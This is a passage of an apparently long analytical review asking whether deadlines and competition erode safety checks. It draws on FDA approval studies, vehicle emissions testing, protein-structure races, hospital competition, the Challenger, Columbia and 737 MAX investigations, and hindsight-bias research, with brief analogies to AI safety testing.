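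In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the paper left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. When they used a corrected dataset and added the variables they thought were missing, the relation between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. This is plausible because the confidence intervals are wide and safety withdrawals are rare, so correcting the records of a handful of drugs could change the result. Because withdrawals are so rare, the lack of a significant effect in the corrected data also isn't good evidence that deadlines are harmless.

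Another study by FDA analysts, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, offers less direct evidence on the dispute. It found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is reassuring about the law as a whole, which brought in money for reviewers as well as deadlines. It doesn't settle whether decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline were worse than others, since extra staff could have improved the average review even if rushed reviews got worse.

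Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined whether anything in the FDA's reviews predicted these problems. Priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have them. Other easily quantified information generally had no association with later problems, and they conclude that reviewers might not be able to avoid such problems with the data they have. If so, a longer review would catch few extra hazards, and the claim that reduced testing misses more hazards (the third link) would be weak in this setting. However, a careful reviewer may notice things that are hard to quantify, such as an odd pattern in a few patients' records.

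### Rushing before the holidays

Regulators also seem to hurry to approve drugs before dates that no law sets. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe.

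Formal targets can't easily explain this pattern. Review periods differ between countries and start on the date of each application. The FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September, so a quota would produce a surge in September, not December. Cohen and colleagues think staff want to finish pending work before a break. In years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs by the end of November, they approved especially many in December.

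Drugs from these surges later had significantly more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, than other drugs approved in the same year for the same kind of disease. The difference was larger for drugs from the busiest Decembers. Cohen and colleagues found that the December drugs were no more novel than other drugs and that regulators had not taken longer to review them. Companies in the American data didn't seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

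This design avoids the worst problem with comparing drugs by their distance from a review deadline. A difficult drug is likely to use up most of its review time, but there is no obvious reason for that time to run out in December. The samples are also much larger, with 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals elsewhere. But staff may still choose which drugs to clear before the holidays, and if they chose the simplest ones, the comparison would understate the harm from rushing.

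The measure of safety is weaker than the measure of timing. Popular drugs attract more reports of adverse effects because more people take them, and many adverse effects go unreported. Cohen and colleagues did run further tests with American data on how widely people used each drug. They acknowledge that their estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed reviews is rough. The estimate also leaves out the patients who benefit from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hastier review could do more good than harm.

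A regulator short of time could reject a doubtful drug as easily as approve it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean towards approval because everyone can see how many drugs they approve, whereas adverse effects may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that a missed formal deadline is obvious at once, while a poor decision damages an agency's reputation slowly, if at all.

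### Car owners who choose their inspector

The FDA has no competitor, so the drug studies can only show the effect of deadlines. Evidence on competition between testers comes from vehicle inspection. Where private garages carry out government-required emissions tests, car owners choose the garage. They usually want the car to pass, because failing means paying for repairs, while most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people.

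In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers suggest that garages attract customers by being lenient, which is illegal but valued by customers, particularly where rules stop garages from competing on price.

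Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regular customer is worth $200 in future business and that wrongly passing a dirty car carries an expected penalty of $50. In a town with one garage, a customer whose car fails has a 10% chance of going elsewhere next time, so failing a dirty car costs the garage $20 on average, less than the penalty for passing it. In a town with ten garages, the chance is 40% and the average loss is $80, so the garage loses less by cheating, even though its staff are no less honest and the penalty is the same.

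The number of competitors isn't random, so garages with more rivals may pass more cars for reasons other than competition. Garages cluster in cities, and if city drivers have newer or better-maintained cars, more of those cars would pass an honest test. Differences between cars are a weaker explanation for why garages lose customers after failing cars. A driver might reasonably leave a garage that failed a car by mistake, but that alone doesn't explain why garages with more rivals also pass more cars.

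This can all happen without a deadline. The inspectors may already have all the time they need, so giving them more wouldn't make the tests stricter. For AI, the result is therefore more relevant to who picks the tester than to how much time testers get. A developer that could choose among competing outside evaluators would be in much the same position as the car owner.

### Races to solve a protein

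Scientists compete under time pressure because the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and record the resulting pattern. They then build a model of the protein's atoms and adjust it until it fits the pattern well enough. Growing better crystals and adjusting the model more patiently give a better structure, but both take time, and another team may publish first.

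Hill and Stein theorize that this risk leads researchers to do the most important work least carefully. A protein that matters to many other researchers attracts more teams. Each team knows it is more likely to be overtaken, so it stops improving its work sooner than it would if it were alone.

They tested the theory with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period they studied. Journals require scientists to deposit their structures there, and the archive's records let researchers measure three things that are usually hard to observe.

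Hill and Stein first had to measure whether teams were competing. They counted a race when two teams deposited structures of identical or nearly identical proteins and the slower team deposited its structure before the faster team's became public. This measure misses races that weren't close, and scientists may also fear rivals who never deposit a structure. For most of the analysis, Hill and Stein therefore used a protein's "potential", the number of citations they would expect based on facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already discuss it.

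They measured speed by counting the days between the X-ray experiment and the deposit of the finished structure. This leaves out growing the crystals, which can take the longest, so they treat their results on speed with more caution than the others. They measured quality by combining three technical scores: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at unrealistic angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them, and the scores don't depend on how interesting the protein is.

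Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure would be worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones. Only about a tenth of the high-potential proteins were in a recorded race, so the results make more sense if scientists were responding to the possibility that they had a rival than to a rival they knew about.

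### Were the contested proteins just harder?

Important proteins might be harder to solve, which would lower their quality scores even if nobody hurried. Among other checks, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality. Their estimates hardly changed, because size had almost no relation to potential. But proteins of the same size can differ in how easily they form crystals.

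A better test uses structural genomics groups, which receive US government funding to solve a wide range of proteins for other scientists to use. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so they have less reason to race. If quality fell with potential only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall by the same amount in both groups. As an invented example, suppose it fell by 0.8 standard deviations among ordinary laboratories and by 0.3 among structural genomics groups. We could then attribute 0.3 to difficulty and 0.5 to racing. Hill and Stein did find a steeper fall among ordinary laboratories.

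This reasoning assumes that important proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups. That could be wrong if, for example, the structural genomics groups have better equipment or pick the important proteins that look easiest.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in a survey of researchers from several scientific fields. They randomly varied how much competition the researchers believed a project faced. Those who believed it was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality control checks. Random assignment rules out differences in project difficulty as the explanation, so this is the strongest evidence among these studies that rivalry itself leads people to check less. But a survey may not capture what researchers do when their own careers are at stake.

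In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations than the winners. Fear of even this moderate penalty seems to be enough to make teams hurry.

Later researchers made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, which usually means repeating the whole experiment for about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, equivalent to about 19,000 to 55,000 repeat experiments. Researchers can improve a poor protein structure later, but a dangerous capability that AI testers miss may do harm before anyone looks again.

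### When competition improves quality

Competition may also improve quality, and hospitals are a good place to check because researchers can measure their quality by how many patients die. In 2006 the National Health Service in England changed its rules so that hospitals were paid only if they attracted patients. Prices were fixed, so hospitals couldn't compete by being cheaper. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* summarises a study of these reforms by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper. The study found that after the reforms, patients in areas where hospitals could more easily compete were less likely to die and spent less time in hospital, at no extra cost.

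In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper studied earlier British reforms, from the 1990s, under which the bodies that paid for treatment chose between hospitals. They compared death rates after heart attacks across places and years with different amounts of competition, and found that more competition seemed to go with worse care.

The results probably differed because of what buyers could see. If buyers can easily compare hospitals' prices or waiting times but not their patients' chances of survival, a hospital can win business by improving the first two and spending less on the third. When the price is fixed and patients care about the standard of treatment, it has to compete on quality. But the two sets of reforms differed in several ways at once, including who chose the hospital, so comparing them can't show that visibility alone made the difference.

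Competition tends to improve quality when buyers can observe it, but can reduce quality when they can't. Fixing prices isn't enough to prevent that decline. Emissions tests got worse with competition even though garages had little scope to compete on price, because leniency was what car owners noticed and wanted.

Protein research suggests that buyers must care about quality enough to go elsewhere, as well as being able to see it. Anyone can look up the quality scores of a protein structure in the archive, but scientists still rush because being first earns more credit than being careful. AI safety testing looks more like emissions testing than hospital care on both counts. Customers can try out a model's speed and ability themselves, but they can't easily tell how thoroughly the developer tested it, and many of the people a misused model could harm aren't customers.

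Competition can also make misconduct more damaging to a company once it is discovered. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. When a company has rivals, customers can more easily leave over a safety shortcut, but only if they learn about it.

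## What did investigators of Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX find about schedules?

Investigators of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* space shuttle losses and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes found that managers had been under heavy pressure over schedules, costs or sales, and that people had skipped or weakened specific safety steps. Some documents show managers giving up a check to save time, but most of these checks had nothing to do with the accident. Investigators often had to infer how the pressure affected the decisions that led to the deaths.

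### Challenger and the planned flight rate

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. On that cold morning, one of these joints failed and let hot gas escape.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, devoted a chapter of its report to pressure on the shuttle programme. NASA had promised routine, economical spaceflight, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The nine missions of 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment, and the Commission concluded that NASA probably couldn't have managed the 15 planned for 1986.

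The strain affected safety in several ways, though none of them caused the joint to fail. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious incident minutes before an attempted launch on 6 January 1986. NASA had also put off buying spare parts to save money. To get *Challenger* ready, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles, and each removal and refitting risked damage.

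Because of the flight rate, one finding about the O-rings did come too late for *Challenger*'s main readiness review. Managers held the review on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, technicians finished inspecting that mission's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. An earlier inspection might not have changed the decision to launch, though, because engineers had seen O-ring erosion on other flights and NASA had kept flying.

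The Commission's clearest example of a deadline overriding a safety measure involved a different rocket, the Centaur booster, which NASA planned to use to send two spacecraft onward from the shuttle in May 1986. If NASA missed the launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Engineers had planned safety improvements for a military version of Centaur, but NASA did not approve them for the first two boosters because it was in a rush to launch. After the accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million for operational and safety improvements to those two boosters.

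### The night before the launch

NASA had already postponed *Challenger*'s launch three times when crosswinds forced it to call off another attempt on 27 January. That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that forecasters expected an unusually cold launch the next morning, at about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers feared that the boosters' O-rings would be stiff from the cold and seal too slowly.

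The Rogers Commission reconstructed that evening's teleconference from testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

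Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed their position and recommended launching, and Marshall accepted. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

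The participants largely agreed on this sequence of events, but not on why Thiokol changed its mind. Lund testified that NASA had always made Thiokol show that a launch was safe, but that night Thiokol's managers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and couldn't. Boisjoly believed his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. When a commissioner asked where the pressure came from, he pointed to NASA's comments on the call. Mason said those comments had made little difference to him.

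The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It thus found commercial pressure from a client, but did not conclude that the launch date itself had forced the decision. It also found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for a launch. Press rumours had suggested that a live link with the crew was planned during the president's State of the Union address, but everyone who would have been involved denied it.

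The best evidence that the schedule mattered is Mulloy's question whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He told the Commission that people had quoted it out of context, and that he had been questioning whether a 53°F limit made sense. Earlier in the evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. A delay of a few hours would have mattered little to NASA, but a temperature limit for every flight could have disrupted launches for the rest of the winter. The planned flight rate may therefore have put more pressure on Marshall than the date of this one launch did.

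Marshall also argued on technical grounds that the joint's problems weren't limited to cold weather, since hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse, but he acknowledged he had no data to quantify his concern. Officials who sincerely found his evidence weak might have objected even without schedule pressure.

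### Vaughan's explanation

The Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after studying NASA's records and interviewing participants. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, and had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal. She called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. It works roughly as follows:

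1. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow for.
2. They analyse it, conclude that there is enough safety margin and record their reasons for continuing to fly.
3. The next flights return safely, which seems to confirm the analysis.
4. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design.

Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it, and nobody has to hide anything. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, told the Commission that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal conditions. Thiokol had cut large pieces out of O-rings in tests and found they still sealed, which gave its managers a technical reason to believe some erosion was safe.

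After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. The Commission judged that the waivers had come at the expense of safety. But in Vaughan's account, issuing them didn't break the rules, because a waiver was an official way to record that engineers had considered a problem and accepted the risk.

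Production pressure has a less direct role in her explanation. NASA's staff had worked with tight budgets and launch dates for so long that these shaped what seemed reasonable to them. The schedule could therefore influence a manager who never consciously chose it over safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, described a more direct effect. In a passage that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later quoted, he argued that engineering work often couldn't keep up with the launch schedule, so people subtly relaxed the safety criteria to certify flights on time.

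If managers knowingly accepted a safety risk to meet a deadline, a later deadline might have changed their decision. But if they had already come to believe that the damage was harmless, extra time would have helped only if somebody used it to question that belief.

### Columbia and a fixed date

*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During its launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to its *Executive Summary*.

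The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes in detail NASA's goal of launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. The schedule was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, but by late summer 2002 delays had used up much of the spare time, and meeting the date would have required ten flights in less than 16 months.

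NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target launch date. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's head every month, and typically more than half of their slides were about how many spare days remained in the schedule. In December 2002 they told him that the most probable launch date was between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the official target stayed the same.

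The slides also show that, to save time, NASA reduced structural inspection requirements for the shuttle and cut back some testing of the station's Node 2. The board reported that NASA had skipped or deferred some tests it had previously required. Seven flight controllers also lacked current certificates during *Columbia*'s last mission. The board attributed this to schedule pressure, since managers had either accepted the delay in certification or been too busy to notice it. This is strong evidence that short schedules reduce safety checks (the second link), because managers recorded some of the changes as ways to save time. But the board traced the accident to the foam, not to these shortcuts.

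### How managers handled the foam

The shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. The tank shed foam on most flights anyway, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job. In 1992, one NASA office classified it as an accepted risk. The 2004 deadline can't explain that decision, because NASA set the deadline about nine years later. The board compared the history of the foam to Vaughan's account of the O-rings.

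In October 2002, three months before *Columbia*'s last flight, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required somebody to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier loss of foam it had noticed from this part of the tank as an anomaly. This time, managers instead asked the tank's project team to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s planned return.

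At a review on 31 October, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The board called the calculation a sleight of hand. It found that foam had come off on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of losing foam at least once in the next two flights was 19% (1 − 0.9²), compared with 2% under the safety office's estimate.

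The board was confident that schedule pressure existed and affected *Columbia*, but more cautious about its effect on the foam decision. It wrote that the need to keep to the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" managers, and that the date may have subtly influenced how they handled both foam strikes. The managers had another reason not to delay the November launch, because it would bring home a space station crew close to the 180-day limit that NASA's astronaut office and flight surgeons had agreed.

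An anomaly classification might not have stopped the flights either. In 1992, NASA launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly unresolved, and after 1997 it flew nine missions while trying to fix another. The classification may still have mattered, because managers who had treated the previous strike as a serious problem might have taken the one on *Columbia* more seriously.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers and one manager made three separate requests for pictures of the damaged wing, but senior managers declined to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the foam mainly because it might delay the next flight. In an email she called the earlier reasons for continuing to fly "lousy". The board concluded that the programme was more concerned about the schedule than about the danger to *Columbia*.

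Even so, managers believed that foam couldn't seriously damage the shuttle, and had said so before engineers analysed the strike. The board did not conclude that they understood the danger and chose the schedule over the crew. The engineers' analysis was also unreliable, because it used a computer model that NASA had tested only on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit *Columbia* was about 1,200 cubic inches. Given their belief about foam, managers might have refused the pictures even with plenty of time before the next launch.

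Senior NASA managers denied that there had been undue pressure to meet the date, but many staff said there had been, and the board found the staff more convincing. It also wrote that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy organisation, and recommended that NASA regularly check whether its deadlines were adding risk. Warwick reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organisational cause of the accident was the loss of NASA's system of checks and balances.

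### The 737 MAX and its rival

The two shuttle disasters offer little evidence on whether rivalry shortens schedules (the first link), because NASA's deadlines came largely from its own promises and its need for political support. Boeing did have a direct competitor, Airbus, which in 2010 announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its popular A320. Boeing responded the following year with the 737 MAX, an updated version of a plane first approved in 1967.

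The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly activated it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. A faulty reading also repeatedly activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and that plane crashed too. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

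*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest investigation of Boeing's decisions. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. They concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to schedule and avoid slowing production, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Production pressure was one of the report's five main themes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The others were faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing staff who acted for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

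### Why Boeing resisted simulator training

The strongest documentary evidence concerns pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, because avoiding that training made the plane cheaper for airlines. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* describes this as a way to win orders. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training.

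This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. The committee obtained minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. In 2017 the chief technical pilot for the 737 rejected the idea that the MAX might require simulator training, writing that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". Most pilots learned of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash.

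AirlineGeeks reports that Boeing assumed pilots would respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, although its own simulator testing had shown that they could take more than ten. Simulator training could have given pilots practice in recognising this failure. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault. Its pilots regained control after a third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them which switches to use.

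These documents link a commercial goal to a specific safety step more directly than the evidence from either shuttle accident. But the goal was mainly to make the plane cheaper to operate, so this was production pressure more than schedule pressure. A later delivery date would not have removed the incentive to avoid simulator training.

### Production rates and undue pressure

The committee also investigated Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Boeing increased 737 production there from 47 to 52 planes a month in 2018 and planned to reach 57. That June, a senior manager, Ed Pierson, warned the head of the 737 programme that employees were exhausted. He recommended stopping the production line so they could catch up, but Boeing kept it running.

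Pierson's warning is strong evidence of pressure in the factory, but its pace is a poor explanation for the Lion Air crash. The failed sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. Boeing had also designed MCAS years before it increased production to 52 planes a month.

In a 2016 internal survey of employees Boeing had authorised to check its planes on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees were supposed to put the regulator's interests first, so the result suggests that one of the main safeguards was under strain. However, employees can feel pressure without approving something unsafe, and the survey did not ask whether pressure had affected the approval of MCAS.

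Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA rules. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant plane in under five months showed that the rules needed to change. Boeing acknowledged that its assumption about pilots' reactions was wrong and said it had learned lessons from the crashes. In 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots after all.

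Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia focused more on what happened to the planes. The Indonesian team listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the lack of information for pilots, a wrongly calibrated sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. It did not list schedule pressure at Boeing. The Ethiopian investigators also blamed MCAS. They attributed the bad sensor data to electrical faults dating from the plane's manufacture, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. If the Ethiopian investigators were right, the factory's problems may have contributed to the second crash.

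### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, leaving a large hole in the cabin wall. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that workers at the Renton factory had removed four bolts holding the door plug in place, so that they could open it and let others repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after they closed the plug. Nobody created the record or inspected the plug, and Boeing delivered the plane without the bolts.

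The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The instructions for removing parts were hard to use, and staff had not been following them properly for at least ten years. Boeing had also mismanaged a drop in its workforce's experience, and nobody on duty when the plug was opened or closed had experience with that task. The FAA's ineffective oversight contributed to the accident. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the problems should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

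Schedule pressure is not part of the NTSB's probable cause, though some factory workers complained in interviews the NTSB published in August 2024 that Boeing was trying to build planes too quickly. Hurrying makes workers more likely to skip paperwork, but those who never learned that it is necessary will skip it even when they have time. Because compliance had been poor for ten years, a single rushed week in 2023 is an incomplete explanation, but constant production pressure could have helped the problem persist.

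The FAA later reported a more direct connection between a deadline and a safety check. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations over a six-month period that included the blowout. Among other things, it found that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague, who had authority to certify planes, had already determined that this one did not meet the required standards. The FAA did not connect this incident to the missing bolts. It had limited 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month after the blowout, and in October 2025 it allowed Boeing to make 42.

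The table lists the main documents that connect pressure to a safety step in each case.

| Case | Source of pressure | Safety step affected | Documents that tie the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Planned rise to 24 flights a year; Thiokol's wish to satisfy NASA | Engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F | Testimony about the teleconference, including Mulloy's remark about April; participants disagree about its effect |
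| *Columbia*, 2003 | Fixed date of 19 February 2004 for Node 2 | Resolving the October 2002 foam loss before flying again; getting pictures of the damaged wing | Briefing slides on spare days, records of the postponed foam report and Ham's emails; the effect on the foam decision is an inference |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Competition with the A320neo; promise to Southwest | Telling pilots about MCAS and training them in a simulator | Minutes of the 2013 meeting, the Southwest agreement and the chief technical pilot's 2017 message |
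| Door plug, 2024 | High production rate, according to some workers | Record of the plug's removal and inspection after closing it | Workers' interviews describe general pressure; the NTSB's probable cause does not mention it |

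## Can an accident investigation show that schedule pressure was the cause?

An accident investigation can sometimes show that pressure led people to weaken a particular safety step, but it can't show how much more likely pressure makes an accident, because investigators rarely examine projects that faced similar pressure without an accident. Investigators also know the outcome when they read the evidence, which can make the accident look more predictable than it was.

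### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began research on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and used the passage to estimate how likely each of four outcomes was. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the event ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of those groups received false information.

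Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, compared with 57% among students who believed the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff made 24 of these comparisons across several events, and in all of them students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

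Some increase could be reasonable, because the result of a war is evidence about how strong each side was. But an investigator has to judge what people could have known beforehand, and Fischhoff's other experiments suggest that this is hard. When he told students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the ending, the increase was 8.7 points.

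FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and others (2021), had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations, enough to put the average person who knew the outcome above about 73% of those who didn't. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may be a report of the same experiment, since it also looked at depressive symptoms and describes its main result in almost the same words.

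Larger reviews also suggest that hindsight bias is modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general knowledge questions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

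An effect of this size wouldn't by itself make a remote danger look obvious. In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and at most multiplied them by 3.5. With the same shift, an engineer who would have put the chance of an accident at 2% beforehand would put it at between 4% and 7% afterwards. The bias may be stronger for disasters, though. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study that found the bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in those about other events, such as elections.

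### How old warnings look afterwards

Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important. Fischhoff's passage about the war included a line about British officers learning caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who didn't know the ending rated this line 4.28 on average. The average was 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

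The same problem affects the memos that engineers wrote before the loss of *Challenger*. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, quotes a memo of 31 July 1985 in which Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who later argued against the launch, warned that a joint failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. On 1 October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!". These warnings look decisive to a reader who knows that *Challenger* was lost the following January.

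But people at the time also had evidence that pointed the other way. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and NASA's Marshall centre told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was a critical problem, but that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak check and met some other conditions. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". The parts of Boisjoly's memo that the Commission quotes don't mention cold weather, and neither did Thiokol's September presentation to Marshall on the O-rings.

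The Commission concluded that the August briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. That may be right, but the people at the briefing also heard a recommendation to continue flying. The essay *Hindsight bias* argues that preventing the accident would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings. Whether that was practical depends on how many such warnings there were, and investigators who start from the part that failed have little reason to count them.

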